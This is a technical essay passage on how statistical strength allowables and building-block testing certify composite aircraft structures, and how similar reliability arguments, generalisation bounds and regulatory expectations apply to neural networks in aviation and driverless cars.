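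The definition needs two percentages: a proportion of specimens, because specimens vary, and a confidence level, because engineers have broken only a few. *Statistical Methods*, another chapter of the military handbook MIL-HDBK-17-1F, gives the example of a material with an average strength of 1,000 megapascals and a standard deviation of 125. Ninety per cent of specimens exceed 840 megapascals, so an engineer who knew this distribution could use 840. An engineer with ten specimens has to estimate, and the procedure is designed to make the estimate low. If many engineers each tested ten specimens, 95 per cent of them would get a figure below 840, and the other 5 per cent would get one that was too high without being able to tell.

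The rule for small aeroplanes, as Tomblin and colleagues quoted it in 2001, required the A-basis standard where a component would lose its structural integrity if a single member failed. The B-basis standard was enough where other members could safely take over the load.

The simplest way to get an allowable is to break n specimens and use the lowest result. Call the true 90 per cent strength z. The lowest result is higher than z only if every specimen happened to exceed z, and the probability of that is 0.90ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence this must be no more than 0.05:

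0.90ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.90 = 28.4, which means 29 specimens.

For an A-basis value the same reasoning gives

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1, which means 299 specimens.

Statisticians call this method distribution-free because it works whatever pattern the strengths follow. It requires only that the specimens are drawn independently and at random from the population. The fraction of specimens that may fall below an allowable is far larger than the failure rates that regulators want for critical systems. A laboratory would have to break about three billion specimens to show by this method that all but one in a billion exceed some strength.

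### Fewer specimens, more assumptions

Breaking 299 specimens for every property in every condition would be very expensive. For compressive strength at room temperature, the smaller of Tomblin and colleagues' two plans uses 18 specimens, six from each of three batches. The larger one, meant for A-basis values, uses 55 from five batches. Engineers can manage with these numbers by assuming that strengths follow a known distribution. If it is the normal distribution, the B-basis value is

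B = x̄ − ks,

where x̄ is the average of the results, s is their standard deviation and k is a factor that shrinks as the number of specimens grows. In one example from MIL-HDBK-17-1F, five specimens broke at 226, 227, 226, 232 and 252 thousand pounds per square inch. The average is 232.6, the standard deviation is 11.13 and k is 3.407, so B is 195. With unlimited data k would be only 1.282. The difference is the penalty for having tested five.

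Even with this penalty, five specimens do not give a stable answer. Suppose the material has a true average strength of 230 and a standard deviation of 10, so that 90 per cent of it is stronger than about 217. Another five specimens might give a B-basis value as low as 180, which would make the structure needlessly heavy, or as high as 220, which would be unsafe.

The handbook's procedure is to try the Weibull, normal and lognormal distributions in turn, and to use a method that assumes none of them if they all fit badly. A small sample may fit more than one of them, and the choice has a modest effect on a B-basis value but a very large effect on estimates of rare low strengths.

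Batches complicate matters because specimens from the same batch tend to resemble one another. To get as much information as n independent specimens would provide, a laboratory needs roughly

ñ = n[1 + (J − 1)ρ]

specimens, where J is the number taken from each batch and ρ is the correlation between specimens in a batch. If 15 independent specimens would be enough, and the laboratory takes three per batch with a correlation of 0.5, it needs 30 specimens from ten batches. Simply pooling the results treats the differences between batches as negligible, and the handbook cautions that the resulting values can be "too optimistic". Engineers are supposed to run a statistical test of whether the batches differ before they pool them.

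Tomblin and colleagues go further and pool results from different temperatures and humidities. They divide each result by the average for its own condition, so the scaled results cluster around 1. In their worked example, the 60 scaled results have a standard deviation of 6.5 per cent. For hot, wet specimens, the B-basis value is 54,100 pounds per square inch and the A-basis value is 49,500.

This method assumes that the scatter is similar in every condition and that the failure mode stays the same. The example does not fully fit the first assumption, because the scatter was 9.6 per cent in the hot, dry specimens and between 4 and 6 per cent in the others. One hot, dry specimen broke at 58,500 pounds per square inch, which the calculation flagged as an outlier, but Tomblin and colleagues kept it in. The A-basis value for that condition came out at 63,600, so one of the 18 specimens was weaker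 than a value that 99 per cent are supposed to exceed. This can happen by chance, but the specimen lay nearly four standard deviations below average, where a normal distribution would put only about one in 20,000. On a real programme, somebody would need to find out why it broke at such a low stress.

### From coupons to a complete wing

A wing has joints, cut-outs and stiffeners that a small flat specimen lacks, so engineers use the building-block approach, testing many small specimens, then fewer larger parts, and finally the full structure. They used it for metal aircraft too, but they rely on it more for composites because composites have more ways to fail.

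| Level | Typical specimen | What the tests add |
|---|---|---|
| Coupon | A small flat laminate, with or without a hole | Basic strength, its scatter, and the effects of heat and moisture |
| Element | A stiffener, a piece of skin or a standard joint | Failure modes of common shapes and connections |
| Detail | A particular joint or access hole, as designed | Stress concentrations in the actual design, and the effect of impact damage |
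| Subcomponent | A wing panel, or a fuselage panel with its frames | How neighbouring parts share loads, and forces that pull plies apart |
| Component | A complete wing, fuselage or fin | Combined loads, and a check on the predictions for the whole structure |

Above the coupon level, engineers predict each test's result before running it. If the part stretches or breaks differently from the prediction, they change the design, the analysis or the test, and may repeat work at a lower level. They move to the next level when the prediction and result agree. In practice, work at different levels often overlaps.

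For the composite tail of the Boeing 777, Feraboli counts 8,059 tests on coupons and elements and about 300 on subcomponents. More than 3,000 of the coupon and element tests were on bolted joints, while only 235 measured the properties of single plies. A manufacturer usually builds two full-scale test articles, one for static strength and the other for durability and damage tolerance.

The statistics come from coupons, the lowest level of testing, because they are cheap enough to break in large numbers. At higher levels, according to MIL-HDBK-3F, the number of specimens is "somewhat arbitrary" and depends on experience, judgement and cost. There was no standard way to validate those levels statistically. The higher-level tests check the analysis. If the analysis correctly predicts local stretching throughout the structure and shows enough strength everywhere, the FAA accepts it, supported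 by the tests, as proof of static strength. If there are too few lower-level tests to validate the analysis, the applicant must load the component beyond ultimate load, because production parts may be weaker than the one tested.

The whole approach assumes, as the handbook states, that fibre has the same strength in a coupon as in the component and that the scatter also carries over, so an allowable from coupons provides the same confidence in a wing. Yet the same chapter explains that data from small specimens cannot always predict how larger parts behave, because defects take different forms in a real structure and new failure modes appear. The intermediate tests are a sensible way to find where the assumption fails, but the need for them means that the 95 per cent confidence strictly applies only to the coupons.

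A manufacturer can avoid the assumption by testing only finished parts. Feraboli compares this with the building-block approach for a carbon-fibre fitting that connects the wing's skin and stiffeners to the side of the fuselage. Testing only finished parts would take 60 full-size fittings, some hot and wet, some with deliberate flaws and some already fatigued. The building-block approach would take over 1,000 coupons. For a one-off part, testing the 60 fittings may be the better choice. But nobody would have studied why they failed where they did, and a fitting of a slightly different shape would need its own set of tests. Coupon data can be reused on later aircraft if the material, the process and the design features are similar.

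### Shared databases

A full set of allowables usually takes several years to produce, so companies have good reason to share them. Metal manufacturers do this routinely, but sharing is harder with composites because two companies could get different strengths from the same roll of material.

Regulators were cautious for this reason. NCAMP, the National Center for Advanced Materials Performance in Wichita, notes that American agencies generally did not accept the composite allowables in older handbook editions without further evidence. NCAMP was set up to refine a data-sharing process developed by an earlier research programme, AGATE, and extend it to the whole industry. The FAA has recognised the refined process since 2010, when it issued *Acceptance of Composite Specifications and Design Values Developed using the NCAMP Process*. Each shared dataset comes with material and processing specifications.

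Tomblin and colleagues' procedure, which the FAA later updated, tests whether a new user of existing material data gets results equivalent to the original ones. The user makes panels in at least two separate cure cycles. For most strength properties, the user breaks eight specimens at room temperature and eight more in hot, wet conditions, then compares the average and the lowest strength with limits calculated from the original data.

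In one example, the original material had an average compressive strength of 58,800 pounds per square inch when hot and wet. For nine specimens of the new material, the average had to reach 55,800 and no specimen could fall below 46,300. All nine met the individual minimum, but the material failed because their average was 51,800.

Tomblin and colleagues set a 5 per cent risk of rejecting material that is as good as the original, and allow one retest. The risk that such material fails both tests is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. The retest protects the company more than it protects passengers, because it also gives inferior material another chance to pass. Testing more specimens would reduce that danger. Differences between laboratories can also mislead, because a new laboratory that prepares specimens more skilfully than the original one may conceal a real loss of strength.

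Passing the statistical tests does not prove that the new user's stiffeners and panels will match the original ones. Tomblin and colleagues recommend that the user run some simple tests on notched laminates before investing in tooling, and then test larger parts. The shared data can also change. In a memo on one carbon-fibre thermoplastic, NCAMP told users that results from a different press would replace the original ones and that new B-basis values would follow. The documents were to remain drafts until then.

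### From a few hundred specimens to very rare failures

Even when an allowable is set so that one specimen in ten may fall below it, the chance of the airliner's structure failing is much lower than one in ten, because designers also apply a safety factor of 1.5 and aircraft rarely meet the loads they are designed for.

The hot, wet specimens in Tomblin and colleagues' example can show roughly how this works, although they do not make the calculation themselves. Average strength was 61,100 pounds per square inch, the pooled scatter was 6.5 per cent and the B-basis value was 54,100. Suppose that a designer sizes a part so that its stress is exactly 54,100 at ultimate load. At limit load the stress is

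54,100 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 36,100 pounds per square inch.

This strength is 6.3 standard deviations below average. About one specimen in seven billion would be that weak if strengths follow a normal distribution, compared with about one in 40,000 if they follow a Weibull distribution with the same average and scatter. Sixty specimens are too few to show which distribution is correct, because even the weakest, relative to its own average, was well above this level. The data therefore leave the estimate uncertain by a factor of more than 100,000.

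Lower loads make up much of the difference. On a flight that reaches only half of limit load, the pessimistic Weibull estimate of the chance of failure falls from one in 40,000 to about one in 20 billion. But a larger structure is more likely to contain a weak spot. If 100 independent regions of a wing all carried the same stress as the specimen, the chance that at least one would fail at limit load would rise to about one in 400. These numbers are not failure rates for a real wing. In these calculations, most of the confidence comes from the safety factor and the loads, and little from the exact percentage in the allowable.

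A design allowable is valid only if the production material matches the test specimens. The FAA therefore wants the test data to come from a mature manufacturing process. If the supplier is still adjusting the material, the data may not capture the variation in what it eventually sells.

The test must also measure the right property. MIL-HDBK-17-1F says that no statistical procedure can correct for a test that measures the wrong thing. Laboratories commonly test glued joints in shear, by sliding one part against the other, but the FAA says this does not reliably predict how long a poorly bonded joint will last and that some form of peel test works better. The FAA traces many bond failures in service to invalid qualification tests or weak production control.

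The factor of 1.5 is a fixed convention and does not come from the specimen data. It protects against a somewhat higher load or a somewhat weaker part, but not against a failure mechanism the calculation leaves out. The Comet's factor of 2½ did not protect its cabin from fatigue. The load estimates can also be wrong, as some of Lockheed's were for the Electra.

The last assumption is that the same physics governs the small specimen and the large part, so results from one can be applied to the other. This is usually the best supported assumption, because engineers can calculate the stress in a wing panel, measure it with strain gauges and compare it with the stress that broke the coupons. It can still fail if the test piece differs from the real structure in a way that affects the result, as de Havilland's test section did near its bulkhead.

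### Whether a learned component has coupons

Extending the building-block method to a neural network is again an inference. In a network that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft comes in to land, the smallest parts are individual weights, or perhaps single layers. These make poor coupons because engineers can measure a layer's output but have no independent standard for what that output should be.

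A single test image looks more promising. Engineers can collect images in fog, in low sun and with rain on the lens, much as a laboratory conditions specimens with heat and moisture. They can also borrow the correction for batches. Successive images from one landing are very alike, so each landing is a kind of batch. If a test set has 1,000 images from ten landings and the correlation within a landing is 0.5, it carries about as much information as

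1,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 20 independent images.

Every image passes through the whole network, so testing a network on one image is closer to testing a complete wing under one load case than to testing a coupon. Good results on many images support a claim about similar images, but they do not provide a property, like fibre strength, that an engineer could use in a calculation for a different scene. Engineers can use stress to compare a coupon with a wing panel. There is no established quantity that allows the same comparison between images and gives the point at which the network will fail.

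The remaining candidate is a sub-task, such as finding the edges of the runway, telling a runway from a taxiway or estimating the distance to the threshold, which the engineers might test separately. This resembles the element level, and it is useful where the system really consists of separate parts with defined inputs and outputs. However, the parts may perform differently when joined. Suppose that one part finds the edges correctly in 99 per cent of images, and a second estimates distance correctly in 99 per cent of cases when it receives correct edges. The whole may not be right 98 per cent of the time, as multiplying the two figures would suggest, because in service the second part will receive the first part's actual output, including small errors that its own tests never contained. These errors may have little effect, or an error of a few pixels may become a large error in distance.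 Both parts may also do worst in the same fog, making the whole system much less reliable there than it is on average.

The Uber accident in Tempe involved an interaction of this kind. Changing an object's label and discarding its history might each have looked harmless in a separate test, but together they kept the software from detecting the pedestrian's movement across the road. Airframe engineers would hope to catch such an interaction in a subcomponent test, and replaying difficult recorded scenes through the combined software could have served the same purpose here.

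Tests of sub-tasks are therefore still worth running. They find faults early and cheaply, which was always one reason for the building-block approach, and they do this even if good results on sub-tasks don't predict good results for the whole system. But they cannot support a statistical claim about the whole. For a learned component, that claim has to come from tests of the complete, frozen system, which are more like tests of Feraboli's 60 fittings than of the 1,000 coupons. A retrained network would need its own tests, as a new fitting would.

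This is less of a handicap for a network than for a wing. Manufacturers run their statistical tests on small specimens because they cannot afford to break hundreds of wings, whereas a frozen network can process a million images without wearing out. The expensive part is collecting enough independent landings, in all the weather the operational design domain allows, and establishing the right answer for each.

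## Statistical tests of learned components

Testing does not wear out a frozen network, so engineers can measure its failure rate directly when the target is modest. For the strictest targets, the test would take longer than recorded history.

### Testing to one failure in a billion hours

Suppose that a component fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. Its chance of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no higher than λ, engineers need a run so long that a component exactly at the limit would get through it only one time in twenty:

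e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ.

The reasoning behind the 29 specimens for a B-basis value also applies to failure rates. Showing with 95% confidence that a component's failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the limit for catastrophic conditions, requires about 3 × 10⁹ hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours over their lives accumulates only a fiftieth of that.

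| Rate to be shown, per hour | Failure condition | Failure-free hours needed | One copy, running continuously | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | Minor | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | Major | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | Hazardous | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | Catastrophic | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

These figures assume that the component never fails during the test. If it fails once, the amount of testing required rises from about 3 ÷ λ to 4.7 ÷ λ.

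*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, examined several ways around the problem. It treated software failures as random because a program's errors do not change, but the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably. A flight control program may take ten inputs per second. To keep its chance of failing during a ten-hour flight below one in a billion, it must fail on fewer than about three inputs in a million billion.

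Repeatedly testing and repairing the program until its failure rate is low enough would also take too long. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98 per cent after one repair to 0.08 per cent after six. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target failure rate after 23 repairs. Waiting for the last of those 23 faults to appear would take about 340,000 years, which is the same as the earlier figure by coincidence.

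Another approach is to have three teams write the program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion. At one execution per second, that is roughly 10⁻⁸ joint failures per hour. If the failures are not independent, the rate could be anything up to about 10⁻², and showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

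Some inputs are harder than others, which partly explains why the failure of one version makes the failure of the next more likely (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*). The same would apply to two neural networks that both have to find a runway in fog.

Butler and Finelli did find an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly on each one. Engineers can measure even very low failure rates in such systems. At a tenth of a second per test and a failure rate at the one-in-a-billion level, a system that receives one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing to reach its first expected failure, and one that receives an input a month would need 16 days. A learned component that makes one decision per flight might qualify, but a camera system that processes several images per second would not.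 Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their own earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and agreed that fast computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible. They thought the doubt would then be about the test equipment and the means of deciding which answers are right. They also denied the common claim that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing could show.

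Their 1993 paper used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with beliefs about an unknown failure rate and revises them as evidence arrives. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge, the chance that a system will run for a further t hours, after t₀ hours without failure, is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one in two. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must first see a billion hours without failure. An observer who wants an even chance of a million hours but can test for only a thousand must be almost certain before the test that the component will last a million.

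Littlewood and Strigini then asked where such a strong belief could come from. A good record with earlier products supports it less than one might expect. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer without other knowledge should put the chance of the next success at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), so after ten successes the next attempt still has a one in twelve chance of failing. Mechanical engineers can also gain confidence by making a part strong enough for worse conditions than it will meet. That works when failure comes from too much of some identifiable stress, but software usually fails on a particular combination of events, and neural networks have no measure of stress either.

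### How much prior evidence can replace testing

Strigini later worked on a more hopeful approach, conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and no assessor can honestly supply a complete set. In the conservative version, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as being 90 per cent sure that a program has no dangerous faults. Many complete sets of prior beliefs fit that statement, and the assessor uses the worst prediction that any of them gives.

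Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, worked this out for programs that might be free of faults. Let P be the prior probability that the program is fault-free, and let q be its chance of failing on each use if it is not. After n uses without failure, the probability of surviving m more is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] ÷ [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ].

A large q does little harm to the prediction, because a program that bad would almost certainly have failed already. A tiny q also does little harm, because the program will probably keep working. The worst value lies in between, where a faulty program had a fair chance of passing the test. If the future period is as long as the past one, the worst-case chance of no failure is 83 per cent for P = 0.5 and 97 per cent for P = 0.9. As the forecast extends further ahead, this chance falls towards P but never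 below it.

The probability that software is fault-free matters in aviation because the rule behind the 10⁻⁹ figure concerns failures that are not expected in the whole life of an aircraft type. A program that is 90 per cent certain to be fault-free has at least a 90 per cent chance of never failing in that time, however long the fleet flies. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose this as the first scientific explanation of why software certification works. DO-178C sets 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A, and they argue that the additional work gives more confidence that there are no faults. Flight tests, and later the first months of service, then limit the danger from any faults that remain. The explanation is plausible, but they offered it as a hypothesis and had yet to find out whether certifiers recognised it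 and whether the numbers worked.

It is hard to argue that a learned component is free of faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) contrasts simple protection software, which may be fault-free, with driverless cars, whose learned software cannot be expected to be. An image classifier, for example, is not expected to be right about every possible image. After even one test failure, there is also no guaranteed minimum chance of operating without failure in the long run. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), the worst-case chance then tends to zero as the period of future operation grows.

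An assessor can still claim some confidence that a component's failure rate is very low, without claiming that it is nil. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, did this for fatal accidents in driverless cars. Suppose that developers aim for a failure rate of ε, and that an assessor is confident to degree θ, before the test, that they achieved it. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below some less demanding value p, the component must run without failure for about

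n = ln[19(1 − θ) ÷ θ] ÷ (p − ε).

An ordinary statistical test needs 275 million miles without a fatality to show that a car is as safe as an average American driver. Zhao and colleagues calculated that 69 million would be enough for a tester with 90 per cent prior confidence that the car was a hundred times safer than such a driver, but that a tester with only 10 per cent prior confidence would need 476 million.

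The same formula can be applied to an aircraft function that must achieve p = 10⁻⁹ per hour and whose developers aimed for ε = 10⁻¹¹:

| Confidence before testing that the aim was met | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 590,000 years |
| 50% | 340,000 years |
| 90% | 86,000 years |
| 94% | 22,000 years |
| 95% or more | None |

At 90 per cent, the prior evidence cuts the required testing by three-quarters, but the remainder is still impossible to carry out. The test becomes unnecessary only if the assessor was already as confident as it was supposed to make them. For targets this strict, conservative Bayesian inference mostly shows how much of the claim rests on earlier evidence. The method is more useful for modest targets. In another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, for a claim of one failure per thousand miles, strong prior confidence brought the requirement below 1,000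 miles, while an ordinary test needed two to three times as many.

Somebody also has to justify the 90 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest doing so with simulation, or with a simple safety system without learned parts that engineers can verify by established methods. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, warn that machine learning undermines those methods for the main system, and that engineers can judge a safety monitor's effectiveness only in relation to the particular vehicle it monitors. A developer's record with earlier networks may not help much either. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that using data from previous versions of a learned component is probably infeasible, because the models are so hard to explain.

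All these calculations treat successive tests as independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) examined what happens when an assessor has some doubt about independence. As failure-free tests accumulate, conservative confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. The fall makes sense because a very long run of successes is also what one would see if the tests kept repeating one another.

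### Test-set error and its margin

Machine-learning engineers usually measure errors per input. The test-set error is the fraction of test inputs that the network gets wrong. They want to know the true error, which is the probability of a wrong answer on a new input drawn in the same way. A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how far apart these two errors can be.

The simplest one uses Hoeffding's inequality. If a test set contains n independent inputs that played no part in training, the chance that its error differs from the true error by ε or more is at most

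2e^(−2nε²).

For a margin of 0.001 (a tenth of a percentage point) and 95 per cent confidence, the expression must be no more than 0.05:

n ≥ ln 40 ÷ (2 × 0.001²) ≈ 1.8 million.

If a network gets 0.5 per cent of 1.8 million independent images wrong, its true error rate lies between 0.4 and 0.6 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Halving the margin requires four times as many images. The inequality holds for any network and any kind of input, but because it is so general, it requires a large sample. If a network makes no mistakes, the rule used for failure-free hours applies, and about 3,000 images are enough to show an error rate below 0.1 per cent.

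Neither number is close to an acceptable failure rate for critical equipment. A network with an error of 0.001 that processes ten images per second makes 36 mistakes an hour. The rest of the system must tolerate single mistakes, and the danger comes from several in a row. Successive images of one approach are so alike that a network that misreads the first will often misread the next four, so five consecutive mistakes are far more likely than the 10⁻¹⁵ probability they would have if mistakes were independent.

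Engineers would prefer to use the training data too, since they have so much of it. They cannot apply the same formula, because training picked the weights to suit those particular examples. One remedy is to allow for every network that training could have produced. If there are M of them, the margin becomes

ε = √[ln(2M ÷ 0.05) ÷ 2n].

A small network with 40,000 weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 1.28 million bits, so M is 2 to the power of 1.28 million. With a million training images, the margin is then about 0.67. Under this bound, a network that made no mistakes in training could still be wrong about two-thirds of new images. For a network with millions of weights, the margin exceeds 1, so the bound rules out no error rate. Theorists have found tighter bounds, but using an independent test set is still the simpler way to get a small margin.

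### Test sets that engineers use more than once

A test set gives a reliable estimate of a network's error only if nobody used it to choose that network. Suppose a team trains 1,000 networks, each with a true error of 1 per cent, and tests them all on the same 10,000 images. On average, a network will make 100 mistakes. If the networks' mistakes are independent, the best of the 1,000 will make about 70 through luck alone. The team would pick that network and report an error of 0.7 per cent, although the network is no better than the others.

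The formula with M can correct for this. For 1,000 candidates and a margin of 0.001, the test set has to grow from 1.8 million images to 5.3 million. That increase is tolerable, but it covers only candidates that the team fixed in advance. Engineers usually look at the mistakes, collect more training images of the same kind and test again, so each new network depends on earlier results. The correction then has to be much larger, and the team can calculate it only if it has recorded every use of the test set.

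De Havilland's fatigue test on the Comet cabin went wrong in a comparable way, because an earlier strength test had made the specimen more resistant to fatigue. In both cases, earlier testing made the test less representative of service and the result too favorable. This can happen even when the people involved are honest and careful.

The two cases need different remedies. The Comet's test section was physically different from the cabins that carried passengers, so De Havilland needed a new specimen. A network in service can be an exact copy of the one tested, but the test images have lost their value because the network was selected for doing well on them and will process different ones in flight. Its developers therefore need new data.

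The damage also happens differently. A load test stretches metal whether or not anyone reads the gauges, whereas running a frozen network on a test image changes neither, and the result does harm only when somebody acts on it. A separate team could therefore preserve most of the test set's value by keeping the images sealed and telling the developers only whether the network had passed. The error is also easier to estimate. Given a full record of the tests, statisticians can put an upper limit on how much reuse has inflated a network's score without knowing how the network works, whereas nobody could have calculated how much the strength test had inflated the Comet's fatigue result without first understanding cold-working.

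### Data drawn as in service

Even an untouched test set supports a claim only about inputs drawn in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that test cases for ordinary software must likewise be statistically representative of operational use, and that reliability may differ greatly from one user to another.

For a learned component, the operational design domain is supposed to describe that use. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) explains that EASA wants one for the learned part, in finer detail than the description of the whole system's operating conditions. It must give each operating parameter's range and distribution, or how often each value occurs. Developers use it to check whether their data are complete and representative, to estimate how well the network generalises and to define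 what the network should do with inputs from outside the domain. EASA does not tell developers how to draw one up, so the paper sets out to supply a method.

The distribution matters as much as the range. Imagine a runway-finding network that is wrong about 0.1 per cent of ordinary images and 5 per cent of images with the sun low ahead. If low sun makes up 2 per cent of the test set, the overall error is

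0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.05 ≈ 0.2 per cent.

An airline then uses the network on winter routes, where low sun makes up 20 per cent of approaches:

0.80 × 0.001 + 0.20 × 0.05 ≈ 1.1 per cent.

The error is more than five times as high, although every approach was inside the permitted range and the network had not changed. A test set of 1.8 million images would not have prevented this, because it would have measured the error very precisely for the wrong mixture of conditions. Engineers call such a change in the mixture between test and service a distribution shift.

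If the developers recorded the error for low sun separately, they can recalculate the total error for any mixture. They cannot do this for a condition that nobody thought to record, such as a new pattern of runway lights or a slow clouding of the lens. The test set also has too few images to cover every combination of conditions, since ten parameters with five bands each give almost ten million combinations. An operational design domain can therefore specify all ten parameters correctly and still contain many untested combinations. It also leaves out any parameter that nobody thought of.

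How far old evidence carries over to new conditions depends heavily on what the assessor assumes. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that had covered 69 million miles in one city without a fatality, just enough to support their claim there. If the assessor is certain that a second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing. It needs about 19 million more miles in the second city if the assessor is 99 per cent sure, and about 170 million, more than the first city required, if the assessor is only 80 per cent sure. The same figures apply if the city stays the same but the developers replace the car's software with a new version.

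The more recent *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) also gives old evidence much less weight. It considers a vehicle moving to an easier domain, where adverse scenarios make up 9 per cent of the total instead of 14. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that the vehicle will be no less safe there. In the worked example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old domain counted as about 120 in the new one. Both studies calculate from assumed beliefs and do not measure how much accuracy a real network loses, but they show that a small doubt about whether conditions have changed can remove most of the value of a long test record.

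### What the regulators ask for

The FAA has told industry which properties of a trained model it wants evidence about. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six. The last column below shows how each applies to the runway-finding network.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output agrees with the expected output in the data | Distance between the edges the network draws and the surveyed edges |
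| Behaviour | What the model does inside its operational design domain, and outside it | What it reports in fog thicker than the domain allows |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions | Average error on landings it has never seen |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | A 95 per cent interval around the estimated error |
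| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | Movement of the edges when the image becomes slightly brighter |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid input values | Landings at every permitted sun angle and visibility |

Applicants are expected to turn these into requirements for their own system and then show that the finished model meets them. A test set can supply figures for precision, expected error and confidence. It gives only examples of sensitivity, and formal robustness proofs may provide better evidence. A good score on the test set cannot show that the data are complete, because completeness is a property of the test set itself.

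An average can also hide the type of error, and missing a runway has different consequences from detecting one that isn't there. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a monitor in a driverless car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In the paper's example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. A coarser log would record only that there were four failures. The paper finds that claims based on such a log can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

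They also describe how hard it can be to establish the right answer. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, that does not prove braking was necessary. Somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, usually by simulation, so the label is only as accurate as the simulation. If the monitor's error rate is one in a thousand, a few wrong labels per thousand would outnumber the errors that engineers are trying to measure.

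EASA asks for some of the same evidence in a different form. Applicants must choose performance measures and check the model against them on independent data. Objective LM-04 calls for quantified generalisation bounds, which Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to provide through both extensive tests and theoretical analysis. Given the figures above, applicants would rely mainly on the tests.

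EASA set the objective before there was an agreed way to meet it. The second issue of EASA's *Concept Paper*, published in March 2024, describes its guidance as neither definitive nor detailed. It leaves the acceptable methods to be completed, partly using results from Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), a research project under the European Union's Horizon Europe programme. The project was meant to investigate practical ways of demonstrating generalisation bounds and assess whether the available verification tools were feasible.

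EASA's initial restriction to levels C and D makes statistical testing more practical, whatever the reasons for it. Level C normally has a limit of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, which takes 300,000 hours without failure to demonstrate. A hundred computers could replay that much flying in four months, but the developers would first have to collect and label enough suitable recordings.

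## Full-scale tests and accelerated tests

Manufacturers usually build two complete airframes for testing. The static test airframe has to carry the heaviest loads once, while the fatigue test airframe has to carry ordinary loads repeatedly, for longer than any aircraft of the type will fly. Each test uses a single specimen, which may be stronger than most, so engineers make the test harsher than service by a calculated amount. Doing the same for a learned component would need a similar calculation.

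### The Boeing 787's two test airframes

The Boeing 787 airliner has wings and a fuselage made mainly of carbon-fibre composite. Boeing's *787 Quality Information* describes static tests that ran from September 2008 to March 2010. Engineers took the airframe first to limit load and later to ultimate load. They bent the wings upwards by about 7.6 metres and pressurised the fuselage to 150 per cent of its maximum operating condition.

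A static test shows that one airframe, as built, can carry the applied load. It also checks the analysis, which must cover the load cases the test did not include.

Whole airframes sometimes fail in ways nobody predicted. Whitehead, Kan and colleagues (1986), in *Certification Testing Methodology for Composite Structure, Volume II*, a study for the US Navy and the FAA, mention three full-scale composite tests that all ended in an unexpected type of failure. They attribute most such failures to forces that pull the plies apart. According to James (2015), in *Dreamliners don't crack*, the 787's fatigue test began 18 months late because engineers had found an unexpected design flaw where the wing joins the body.

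Boeing's fatigue test of the 787 ran from 2010 to 2015. Hydraulic jacks pushed and pulled on a complete airframe to simulate every phase of flight, and Boeing also tested a separate forward fuselage section. The test simulated up to 165,000 flights, 3.75 times the design life of 44,000. An average 787 makes about 600 flights a year and would need 275 years to fly that many. By April 2024, the busiest 787 in service had made about 16,500 flights, a tenth of the test total.

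Boeing reports "no findings of composite airframe fatigue" on a page that rebuts claims about the aircraft's structural integrity. This is the manufacturer's own summary, and it doesn't cover the metal parts. It is still strong evidence that ordinary flying doesn't quickly wear out the composite structure of an airframe like the one on the test rig.

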